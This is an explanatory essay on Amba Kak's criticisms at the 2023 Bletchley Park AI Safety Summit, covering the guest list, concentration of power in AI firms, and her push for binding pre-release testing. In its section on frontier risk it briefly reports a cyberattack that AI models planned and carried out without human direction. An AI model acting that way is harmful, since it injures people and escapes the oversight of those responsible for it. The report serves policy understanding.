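# Amba Kak at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

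## What was the Bletchley Park summit, and who was in the room when Kak spoke?

Amba Kak is a technology policy researcher who leads the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the industry behind it. On 2 November 2023 Kak addressed government leaders and AI company executives at the AI Safety Summit. The British government hosted this two-day international meeting at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War.

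Kak spoke mainly about concentration of power, meaning a few companies' control over the data, computing power, talent and capital that AI needs. She also objected to the make-up of the meeting, telling the leaders that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room today" (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, published by AI Now in 2023). Civil society here means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as charities, unions, campaign groups and independent research institutes.

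### Why the British government called the summit

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the summit in June 2023. Officials gave the speed of AI development as the reason. The introduction to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance warned that companies might soon release models many times more powerful than those already available, and that even the builders sometimes found such models hard to predict.

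The summit's subject was "frontier AI", which officials defined as highly capable general-purpose models that equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day. The UK government explained in a discussion paper for the event that in late 2023 this chiefly meant the large language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Officials concentrated on two dangers from such models, deliberate misuse and loss of human control, and this choice drew much of the criticism that followed. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, defended it at Brookings, a Washington think tank, eleven days after the summit. She argued that the G7, the OECD and the United Nations were all working on AI but that none of them had dealt exclusively with the frontier (Brookings transcript, *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit*, 2023).

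On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to a joint statement. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, whether by intent or by accident, and that their developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in proportion to them, with more openness from companies, better tests and more expertise inside government. The Declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, and each country may take its own approach. It also states that civil society would need to work alongside governments, companies and academia.

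The second day produced a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The countries also backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

### AI Now and Kak's post

The AI Now Institute began in 2017 and has been an independent organisation since mid-2022. Its staff publish policy research on commercial surveillance, the consolidation of power in a few companies and the industry's lack of public accountability. The institute relies on foundations for funding and accepts no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. This policy is relevant because Kak, speaking at Bletchley Park, objected to the guest list over financial interest.

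Until 2022, Kak was senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission, the US regulator for competition and consumer protection, according to *Amba Kak*, a short biography from the Boston broadcaster GBH. At the time of the summit, she was executive director of AI Now. She is now co-executive director with Sarah Myers West.

### Two days with different guests

Delegates from every sector took part on 1 November. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance lists an opening plenary, eight roundtables and a closing panel on AI in education. Four roundtables dealt with kinds of risk, and four with what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do. Journalists could not enter the roundtables, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* noted, but the chairs reported back afterwards. One chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University,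 was among the academic and civil society guests.

On 2 November Sunak convened a much smaller group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan met other countries' ministers in parallel. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, described two sessions under Sunak. The first was only for governments and international bodies: the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. The second added the heads of the leading AI companies, along with academia and civil society, to discuss what to do in the coming year. China had signed the Declaration but stayed away from the second day, which British officials reserved for a small group of countries "with shared values", according to Newsday (2023).

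Kak attended on both days and spoke on the second. Her audience included company executives, and in her published text she responds first to testing commitments that the Prime Minister had "just announced". Both details suggest that she spoke in the second of Sunak's two sessions. When she counted the civil society voices "in the room", she almost certainly meant that session, not the whole summit.

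### How many of the 46 were civil society?

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, however, lists 46 bodies under "Academia and civil society", making this the largest group of confirmed attendees, with 38 per cent of the 120 entries. It also lists 40 from industry, 27 governments besides the host, and 7 multilateral organisations.

The heading covers very different kinds of organisation, however. Sorted by what each body is, the 46 divide as follows.

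| Kind of body | Number | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, their departments and academic institutes | 19 | Among them Stanford, Oxford, Columbia, Birmingham, the National University of Singapore and Mila in Quebec |
| State, publicly funded or intergovernmental bodies | 6 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Alan Turing Institute, Responsible AI UK, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi), African Commission on Human and People's Rights |
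| Learned societies | 2 | British Academy, Royal Society |
| Groups working on AI safety and extreme risks | 6 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for the Governance of AI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Grant-making funder | 1 | Open Philanthropy |
| Non-profit bodies that AI companies set up | 2 | Cohere for AI, Partnership on AI |
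| General policy think tanks | 3 | Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, RAND Corporation |
| Independent groups working on technology and the public | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Collective Intelligence Project, Mozilla Foundation, Real ML |

Some of these organisations could be placed in another row, and individual academics can be as critical of the industry as any campaigner. Even so, 27 of the 46 are universities, public bodies or learned societies. Only seven are, like AI Now, independent and focused mainly on AI's effects on the public. The six safety groups are also civil society in the ordinary sense, and leaving them out of the count would be unfair to the organisers. But most of them shared the summit's concern with extreme risks, so they added little of the perspective that Kak found missing.

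The list includes no trade union or union federation to represent workers, but it does include two technology industry bodies: techUK, the British trade association, and the Frontier Model Forum, which four large AI developers founded. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI systems such as faulty facial recognition, came closest to speaking for people whom AI has harmed. Six of the 46 organisations listed are based outside Europe and North America, and all six are universities, state or intergovernmental bodies, or safety groups.

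UKTN, a British technology news site, reported in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* that half of the 40 organisations in the industry column had their headquarters in the United States and that 34 were technology companies. It classed 18 of those 34 as large established firms and 16 as younger companies.

### Who sat at the table on the second day

The only independent count for the smaller meeting comes from the American news outlet Axios, whose article *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* described Kak as "one of three civil society representatives at the summit table". Axios did not name the other two.

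One of them was probably Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) describes a final closed session that brought together Sunak, Kamala Harris (then US Vice President), Giorgia Meloni of Italy, Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, the chief executives of AI companies, and "select civil society groups, including Carnegie". The third representative remains unidentified. The chair's statement on that day's session, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), names only the governments and the ten companies that took part. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023) includes summaries of three ministerial roundtables from the second day, but they name only the chairs, and none covers the session with the company heads.

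If Carnegie did hold one of the three seats, Kak was more isolated than she would seem as one of three, because Carnegie could still criticise the summit but not as an outsider. By Cuéllar's own account, Carnegie staff had worked with the British government on the summit behind the scenes, helped sketch out the idea of an AI institute, and argued for testing models before release. Cuéllar called the result a major diplomatic achievement.

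The list and the table differ so much partly because most of the listed bodies were absent on 2 November. Officials compiled the list for the whole summit, and being on it did not guarantee a place in Sunak's session. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford is on the list, for example, but its professor Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended only the first day.

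The broad heading explains more of the contrast. Officials named ten companies at the second day's session and Axios counted three civil society representatives, a ratio of a little over three to one. The full list has 40 entries from industry and ten from civil society (seven independent technology groups and three general think tanks), a ratio of four to one. These figures are rough, since the third representative may have come from some other kind of group and nobody has published the size of each delegation, but they suggest that the balance was roughly the same on both days. Independent groups were already scarce on the first day, and the academic names on the list made this hard to see.

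Other attendees shared the complaint. In a joint statement dated 1 November, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), twelve civil society participants wrote that the organisers had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI, and that the signatories could not stand in for the many communities AI affects. AI Now signed the statement.

### The open letter of 30 October

The most public protest came on 30 October 2023, before the summit opened, when more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online. The TUC published the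 full text.

The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", and that civil society's involvement had been selective and limited. They asked for people exposed to AI's harms to take part as equals, both at Bletchley Park and in the work to follow, and objected to the summit's emphasis on remote risks. The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, the International Trade Union Confederation, Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International. None of these five is on the government's guest list. Some signatories had ties to the British government, including Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of its AI Council.

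The TUC and Cantwell-Corn, in the Connected by Data release *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, both list AI Now and Mozilla among the letter's signatories. AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation were also on the summit's guest list. Signing the letter was reasonably consistent with attending, because the signatories did not call for a boycott. They complained that invitations were selective, and an invited organisation could make that complaint without arguing for its own inclusion. Three days later, Kak made much the same point to the leaders in person.

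### The organisers' reply

Before the summit, Matt Clifford, the investor who served as Sunak's representative for it, gave the official explanation for the limited guest list. Bletchley Park was a small venue and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, so they planned for about 100 people. In a post that UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported, Clifford wrote that this meant "making very tough decisions about invitations". He said that business places would go to companies building the most powerful models, so that the makers of potentially dangerous systems would come under proper scrutiny.

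Attendance in fact reached about 150 over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The rule on companies was looser in practice too. The list included trade bodies and security firms, and Donelan recalled that a few of the companies present had only about five employees, while executives of medium-sized listed technology companies complained to Axios that they had no way to get in. The organisers evidently had some room to make exceptions, which weakens the argument that there was too little space for unions, since a single union federation would have needed only one seat.

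Their better argument was that they had consulted civil society beforehand. Officials held events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, and Donelan hosted a roundtable for civil society groups. At Brookings, she described many such discussions, in the UK and abroad, and denied that the summit had been "a closed environment". This answers the charge that nobody consulted civil society at all, but being consulted in October was still less than attending in November, when the leaders and chief executives were present. Alexandra van Huffelen, digital minister of the Netherlands, a participating country, told Computer Weekly that future summits should involve trade unions and other communities more.

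Martin took a more relaxed view in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Martin conceded that AI requires a far bigger discussion than a meeting of about a hundred people, but argued that the experts present held a wide range of views and that the realistic alternative was not to hold a summit at all.

### Why Kak objected

Kak said that the conversation "absolutely benefits from multiple perspectives", and she did not ask for the companies to leave. But she distinguished taking part in the discussion from driving it, and she thought those driving it should represent public interests. AI companies have a direct conflict of interest, because the rules that governments write will affect what the companies may sell and how much they earn. A larger civil society delegation would therefore have answered only part of her objection if the companies had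 still set the terms of the debate.

Governments also represent the public, and a prime minister chaired the session. The chair's statement lists ten countries and the European Union at the session, about as many as there were companies. Governments had a practical reason to include the companies, since officials cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer hands it over. Martin similarly argued that progress required partnership with the firms already investing billions, even though those firms might use regulation to shut out competitors.

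By Kak's standard, many of those at the table did represent public interests, at least formally. Her objection must therefore be about the companies' influence over the governments sitting beside them, which a count of seats cannot measure. The session was closed, and the official papers do not record who said what.

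## What did Kak say was wrong with the summit's focus on frontier risks?

Kak argued that governments were discussing what the most capable models might one day do while the race to build those models made a few companies more powerful. She also questioned what officials meant by safety, because their plans dealt with future models and barely addressed people already harmed by existing systems.

Kak had held her view about power since at least April 2023, when she and West published a report arguing that AI is fundamentally about power concentrating in the largest technology companies. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* later restated this argument.

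### From scale to concentration of power

At Bletchley Park, Kak said that conversations about AI, including those at the summit, had a "linearity and inevitability". People assumed that larger scale, meaning more data and computing power for each new model, would produce more capable AI. Kak did not dispute this in her remarks, but she objected that people were neglecting a consequence.

Larger models need more chips, cloud computing (processing power rented from someone else's data centres) and high-quality data. Few companies control these resources. Kak named Nvidia, which she said had a near monopoly on chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which lead in cloud computing. She said the big technology companies' own datasets gave them "an undeniable advantage". If so, each increase in scale makes everyone else more dependent on already dominant companies. Kak said these companies had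 grown rich on the "surveillance business model", broadly the collection of personal data for profit, and that regulators had acted too late.

Kak covered this in a few sentences. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and West, 2023), a report that AI Now published two months before the summit, explains the mechanism in more detail. The computing power used in AI models doubled about every 21 months until deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, took hold around 2010, and about every six months after that. Start-ups can rarely afford to build their own supply, so they take computing credits from a large technology company or sign some other contract with one. OpenAI, the most prominent newcomer, had a partnership with Microsoft.

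Vipra and West also argued that the cloud companies have a financial reason to keep AI research dependent on scale, because they have already paid for the data centres. They drew on the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. On this account, researchers who want to try smaller or different kinds of model face rising costs, and the field's reliance on a few suppliers reinforces itself.

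The argument depends on scale remaining the main route to better AI. If researchers could build equally capable models with far less computing power, the owners of chips and data centres would lose some of their power. Delegates discussed this at the summit. According to the UK government's summaries of the first day, participants in the roundtable on responsible scaling, which Donelan chaired, noted "a continuing debate" about how far to scale and whether scaling was inevitable. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the roundtable on the role of scientists. Its summary states that current models "are not the answer" and warns against the concentration of power already seen with the internet.

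The link between scale and power did come up, but that warning is one sentence in the summaries of eight roundtables. The official record therefore supports Kak's description of the link as "under-emphasized".

### The harms on Kak's list

Kak told the leaders that concentration of power was bad for innovation and national security, created risks to the financial system, and was deepening global inequality "by leaps and bounds". She emphasized democracy most, objecting that a handful of private companies had outsized influence over economic and political institutions.

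In her short speech, Kak gave no figures for any of these harms. Her claim about innovation is the easiest to expand on. *Big techs' AI empire*, a World Commerce Review column on the AI supply chain, argues that a few providers can steer innovation towards whatever earns them the most, even where society would gain more from something else. Kak did not explain her claim about national security, so it is harder to assess. She cited outside authorities only for her claim about financial stability.

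### What the SEC chair and the Bank of England had said

Kak said the heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Bank of England had warned about "single points of failure", components whose breakdown would bring down everything that relies on them. Both institutions had indeed warned about reliance on a small number of technology suppliers, but they were concerned about different dangers.

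Gary Gensler, then SEC chair, gave the fuller account in a July 2023 speech (Gensler 2023, *SEC Chair Gensler Speaks About the Financial Risks of Artificial Intelligence*). He began with a version of the argument from scale. Companies build applications on a general "base model", using those applications produces data that improves the model, and the better model attracts more companies. One or a few AI platforms could come to dominate as a result. If many banks and investors then took the same signal from the same model, they might all make similar decisions, which economists call herding. Gensler thought this could make the financial system more fragile, and that rules designed to check each firm separately would not be enough.

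Gensler repeated the warning shortly before Bletchley Park. In a Financial Times interview published on 15 October, he said it was "almost inevitable" that AI would cause a financial crisis within a decade unless regulators intervened quickly, according to BTW Media's *SEC chairman AI threatens financial stability calls for swift regulatory action*. He called it a "horizontal issue" because many institutions might depend on the same underlying model or data supplier, according to Vice's *SEC Head Financial Crash Caused by AI Nearly Unavoidable*.

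Herding differs slightly from a single point of failure, because a shared model could work as its developer intended and still lead a thousand investors to sell the same asset. Gensler came closer to Kak's phrase in other comments reported by CFO Dive, where he predicted "concentrated nodes in the financial system" and probably no more than four AI platforms in finance.

The Bank of England's earlier warning about breakdowns concerned cloud computing. In its Financial Stability Report of July 2021, the Bank wrote that growing reliance on a small number of cloud providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly. Finextra's *Bank of England frets over stability of Big Tech cloud providers* quotes the passage. The Bank's prominent warning that wider use of AI could itself bring systemic risk came on 6 December 2023, five weeks after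 Kak spoke, as Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Review AI Risks to British Financial System* (2023) shows.

Kak therefore conflated a warning about AI and herding with one about cloud outages, using a phrase from Vipra and West's AI Now report for both. This was imprecise but not seriously misleading, since the cloud companies are also among the main suppliers of AI.

Bank of England officials have since moved towards Kak's view. Tom Mutton, a Bank official, said in July 2025 that the growing concentration of AI-related cloud services, models and data needed "very careful" examination (Seers and Hersey, 2025, *Bank of England sounds warning over concentration in AI-related services*). The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes work by a group of officials and firms on the risk of depending on a few outside providers of AI models.

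### "Safety for whom?"

In her published reaction to the testing commitments, Kak asked how governments were defining safety and "safety for whom". She argued that AI safety could not be only a scientific matter studied in laboratories, and that researchers also had to examine systems where organisations use them, to protect the people affected.

The distinction matters because some harms depend on the setting as much as on the model. A laboratory test might show that a model can help someone write malicious software, but it would probably not show that an insurer was relying on the model to refuse claims, or that claimants had no way to appeal.

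Kak also warned against giving the present "a clean chit", an Indian expression for a clean bill of health. The summit's testing plan applied to new models before release. She asked what would happen to systems that were already available to the public and had known effects on jobs, privacy and the spread of information.

Kak cited Kamala Harris, who had spoken at the US embassy in London the day before. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity and demanded global action. But she argued that other threats "also feel existential" to the people who face them. Of an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her other examples were a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit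 fake images, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction.

Harris was using "existential" in a second sense, to mean a grave threat to one person's life or liberty rather than a threat to the survival of the species. Her examples are a good reason to count present harms as part of AI safety, but they do not show that catastrophic risks deserve less attention. Harris did not claim that they do, and she called for governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Kak mentioned only the health cover and facial recognition cases, and left out what Harris had said about threats to humanity as a whole.

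### How far the agenda already covered present harms

The organisers could reasonably reply that the UK government programme of 16 October, more than two weeks before the summit, already listed a roundtable on election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Schaake chaired the roundtable, and its published summary is close to Kak's position. It describes the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It also calls for tests that account for how people use AI in the real world, and for clearer application of existing rules on issues such as privacy.

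The Bletchley Declaration likewise names fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the issues countries need to address. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who had criticised the attention given to existential risk, wrote that he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks it covered, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*.

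Kak told TIME that early signs had pointed to a summit almost entirely about distant harms, and she too welcomed what looked like a late change to include nearer ones. Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that Kak took from the Declaration that near-term problems needed attention and were "not disconnected from the long-term".

Others defended the narrow scope. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the British government precise in limiting the summit to the safety of the most advanced general models, and judged the result a substantive contribution to AI governance. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, concluded that Sunak could point to a summit that "achieved aims, albeit narrow ones". A two-day meeting has to leave most things out, and Donelan's argument that other international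 bodies already covered the rest of AI was fair.

Still, one of the eight roundtables on the first day was about present harms, and the main practical result of the second day was a plan for testing new models. Kak's criticism is best read as one of priorities. The broader agenda also did little to address her argument about power, because a declaration can list every harm that AI causes and still leave the same companies in control of the chips, the cloud and the data.

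### "Complete industry capture"

Kak was blunter in the TIME interview than in front of the leaders. "There has been a complete industry capture of this conversation," she told Perrigo, "and in many ways this summit reflects that." Industry capture means that the companies to be regulated set the terms of the policy debate. Kak argued that power in the technology industry was becoming more concentrated, and that if companies set the tone, calling for regulation would not help because the resulting rules would further entrench the industry's interests.

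Even Ciaran Martin, who defended the summit, acknowledged this danger in his Blavatnik School of Government essay. A company with thousands of staff can afford testing and paperwork more easily than a new competitor can.

Donelan's conduct gave critics some evidence for their case. On the eve of the summit, she told technology executives at a reception in Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. Governments also did not try to agree on enforceable rules at Bletchley Park.

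But "complete" was too strong. The companies disagreed among themselves. Martin recalled that Facebook's owner, Meta, sent a strong team to argue that the dangers were relatively mild, and Perrigo found industry attendees divided over whether developers should release their models openly. The roundtable on scaling concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". Kak herself welcomed the wider agenda, which also suggests that critics had some influence. *The case for a little AI regulation*, a Platformer newsletter article published during the summit, argued more generally that a safety rule is not "regulatory capture" merely because large companies support it, and noted that some of their challengers also wanted government to intervene.

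People who feared catastrophe from AI were divided about the summit. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture and a prominent voice on existential threats, told TIME that Britain had done "something really phenomenal". He saw the summit as a place to lay groundwork rather than make policy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of AI escaping human control, was much harsher about the companies. The Oxford Scientist quoted him as saying that their voluntary safety commitments all implied "imposing huge and unnecessary risks on civilization". Soares and Kak would disagree about which danger matters most, but his criticism shows that people who believe in frontier risk can also object to letting AI companies decide how to manage it.

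### Do frontier risk and concentration of power compete for attention?

Martin feared that exaggerated talk of extinction would divert effort from present AI risks, because governments have limited time and staff. He compared AI with cyber security, where officials once worried about a "Cyber 9/11" that never came. Meanwhile, they paid too little attention to ordinary software flaws, which led to data theft and disruption on an industrial scale.

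Events since 2023 have weakened the comparison. The roundtable on loss of control recorded that AI systems then needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and had little ability to act in the world. By 2026 that was out of date. Insurance Business' *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability* described an attack that AI models worked out and carried out without human direction. OpenAI called it an unprecedented cyber incident. The attack makes loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation, though one attack is not evidence of a threat to humanity.

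Concentration also persists. In *The State as Tenant*, Commuri (2026) wrote that three providers underpin most of the world's cloud workloads. He also noted that in one failure of shared infrastructure, organisations lost about $5.4 billion and insurers covered only around $800 million.

These developments can make each other worse, because more capable AI makes a successful attack more likely and reliance on a few suppliers increases the number of victims. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, described this connection in a letter to G20 finance ministers dated 28 August 2026. He wrote it as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system (Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*). Bailey called frontier AI "the most immediate concern from a financial stability perspective" because advanced models could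 make attacks faster and more sophisticated (CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*). He added that disruption can spread between countries through "common technology providers" (TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*). He also warned of a market downturn if the boom in AI investment collapsed (the OECD's *Bank of England Governor Warns of AI-Driven Financial System Risks*, 2026).

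Competition between the dominant companies may add to the danger. Vipra and West argued that cloud providers try to protect their position by racing to release products before they are ready. If so, concentration of power is one cause of unsafe frontier models, and a summit on frontier safety had good reason to discuss it.

The concentration of power in a few AI companies is hard to remedy. Governments can supervise a small number of developers more easily, and control over chips gives officials a means of enforcement. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, proposed in 2023 that only companies able to show safe and ethical use should be allowed to buy the chips. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely, but the first-day roundtable on unpredictable advances warned that nobody can withdraw an open model once its dangerous abilities come to light. Jess Whittlestone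 of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who attended the summit, told TIME that delegates had wanted to move past a simple choice between open and closed models but had not agreed on an alternative.

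## What did Kak want governments to do instead?

Kak wanted governments to replace the summit's promises with laws. On 2 November 2023, she was responding to a statement on safety testing that Sunak had just announced, and her main proposals would have let governments enforce it.

### The safety testing statement

The official text, which the UK government published the same day, lists the leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) and the European Union. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Axios put the number of governments at 27 and Cuéllar put it at 28, probably because they confused this text with the Bletchley Declaration.

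The participants agreed on the need to assess powerful new models for dangerous abilities before and after release. Developers accepted responsibility for testing their own models. Governments recognised an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models built in their countries. They also planned to invest in staff to run tests, share results where safe, and work towards common standards. The tests were to cover national security, public safety and significant harms to society.

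Britain's contribution was the AI Safety Institute, a new public body to test models and research their safety. Its first task was to prepare an evaluation process for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" the UK had to their models.

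Almost everything in the statement is an acknowledgement, an ambition or a plan. It creates no legal duty to hand over a model, no penalty for refusing, and no power to stop a release. Axios pointed out that it was also unclear which models governments would test or when.

### Kak's demands on testing and release

In her published text, Kak wrote that it was "great to see global momentum towards independent testing", but in the same sentence she called the companies' voluntary consensus "fragile". Her text is more conditional than Axios's report that she "praised" the testing commitments.

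Kak wanted legislators, who answer to the public, to write testing into national law. She asked why developers would feel able to correct a product when doing so might conflict with the firm's business goals and profit margins. Companies are most tempted to break a voluntary promise when keeping it is expensive, as it is when a nearly finished product has a serious fault.

Kak also asked whether evaluators had the incentives and resources to be independent, and whether they had the "access, transparency and legal protections" they needed. An evaluator who depends on a developer for fees, or for permission to test the next model, has a reason to be lenient. One who can only type questions into the finished product may miss problems that are obvious from the training data. Legal protection matters because a company's terms of use may forbid the probing a good test requires.

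Kak wanted "real enforceable consequences" for any harms that evaluators found. She argued that developers should not release a system widely until they had shown that they had dealt with its risks and complied with existing law. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas today a regulator usually has to show that a product is harmful, often after people have started using it. Her word "widely" seems to allow limited trials.

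Finally, Kak demanded that governments scrutinize products already on sale. The statement provided for tests after release, but it was about the next generation of models.

In her remarks, Kak did not name a regulator, explain who would pay the evaluators, or say how serious a risk would have to be to delay a launch, which left legislators to settle these questions.

### A fault found a week before launch

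Suppose evaluators at the UK institute test a new chatbot a week before its launch and find that certain questions make it reproduce real patients' medical records from its training data.

Under the voluntary statement, the institute has the chatbot only because the company chose to provide it. The evaluators tell the company what they found and may share the result with other governments. The company then decides what to do. It might postpone the launch and retrain the model, or it might add a filter that blocks the most obvious questions and launch on time, especially if a competitor is about to release something similar. Ministers can object, but the company may then be less willing to share its next model. Data protection law still applies, so a regulator could investigate and fine the company, though perhaps only after millions of people have used the product.

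Under Kak's proposals, the evaluators would have a legal right to the access they needed and could report the fault without fear of a lawsuit. Before any wide release, the company would have to show that its repair worked and that the chatbot complied with data protection law, and it would face a penalty if it launched without doing so. If the evaluators found the same fault in a chatbot already on sale, its developer would also be accountable for it.

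Deciding when a repair is good enough is the difficult part. If a filter stopped 99 of every 100 attempts to extract a record, somebody would have to decide whether the remaining one justified a delay. The evaluators might also be wrong, and the company would then lose money needlessly. A law of this kind would therefore need a clear standard of proof and a quick appeals process.

### The competition measures

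Testing would do little about concentration of power. For this problem, Kak pointed to three measures outside the summit, which she called signs of growing momentum.

The first was President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register (2023). Biden told agencies working on AI policy to use their powers to promote competition, including by addressing "risks arising from concentrated control of key inputs", which is close to Kak's argument. The wording was much softer for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), her former employer, which Biden "encouraged" to consider whether to use its existing powers, including rulemaking, to ensure fair competition in AI. The FTC is an independent agency, and Biden generally encouraged such agencies to act but instructed others to.

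Kak's second example was draft guidance on how federal agencies should buy AI, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. She called it a "mandate" to consider competition, but the draft that the White House (2023) put out for public comment only recommended it. Agencies were advised to take steps, such as favouring products that work with those of other suppliers, to ensure that their purchases did not "improperly entrench incumbents". Even a recommendation could matter, because the federal government is such a large customer. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), which announced the final version, put federal spending on information technology at more than $100 billion in 2023.

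The third was *AI Foundation Models* (2023), a report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on the large general models on which companies build chatbots and other products. The CMA found that a developer of these models needs computing power, data, technical expertise and capital, almost the same list as Kak's. It worried that if only a handful of firms could get these inputs, those firms might keep their models closed and impose unfair prices and terms. It also noted that Microsoft and Google were investing in OpenAI and Anthropic while selling them cloud services.

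But the CMA was more cautious than Kak. It counted about 160 foundation models, found open and closed ones competing, and presented domination by a few firms as one of several possible outcomes. Its report gives more support to her account of how concentration might happen than to her claim that it already had.

### The joint communique of 1 November

Like Kak, seven organisations and five individuals asked for binding rules in a civil society communique, which the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) published on the summit's first day. The organisations were the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, CDT, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The individuals were Camille Francois, Alondra Nelson, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake.

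The signatories asked governments to start by enforcing the laws that already applied to AI, and to add new ones where necessary. The new laws should require independent testing at every stage of development and use, give people a way to seek redress, make someone legally liable when things go wrong, and let regulators impose sanctions. They said safety rules had helped innovation in medicines, cars and aircraft.

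The communique's twelve signatories wanted any new institute to be clearly independent from industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access to data. They also wanted evaluators to ask whether AI was the right tool for a task at all, which Kak did not raise in her remarks. Her sentence about AI safety being more than a laboratory science comes almost word for word from the communique, so all twelve signatories deserve credit for it.

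The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's signature is significant because the group works on extreme risks, the summit's main concern, and also thought voluntary measures were inadequate.

### The case for starting with voluntary tests

Sunak accepted that "binding requirements will likely be necessary", according to Guernsey Press' *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). But he argued that legislation is slow, AI was developing quickly, and governments needed evidence from the institute's tests before they could know what to legislate for. A week earlier, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) made a similar case, describing the summit and the institute as possible "important first steps" that would not deliver an international regulatory framework.

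This argument was strong when applied to new kinds of danger. Governments had little experience of testing whether a model could, say, help someone build a weapon, and Cuéllar noted that experts had yet to create the "tripwires" that would bring certain models under closer scrutiny. A law that fixed a poor test in place might have given false reassurance. The argument was weaker for familiar harms. The communique's signatories wrote that a decade of evidence already existed on discrimination, privacy and security failures, and that the need for research elsewhere was no reason to wait. Sunak's plan also set no date for replacing voluntary tests with law.

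### Would strict rules help the largest companies?

A legal bar on release could make concentration worse, since large companies can bear the cost of testing more easily than new competitors, as Ciaran Martin acknowledged. Some academics had a related worry that Biden's order favoured private companies over people who develop AI openly. In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology warned of "huge repercussions" for open-source AI and open science.

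Legislators could reduce the problem by scaling the duties to a developer's size or a product's number of users, or by paying for tests with public money. Kak proposed none of these measures at Bletchley Park. Without a measure like these, her demands on release would work against those on competition.

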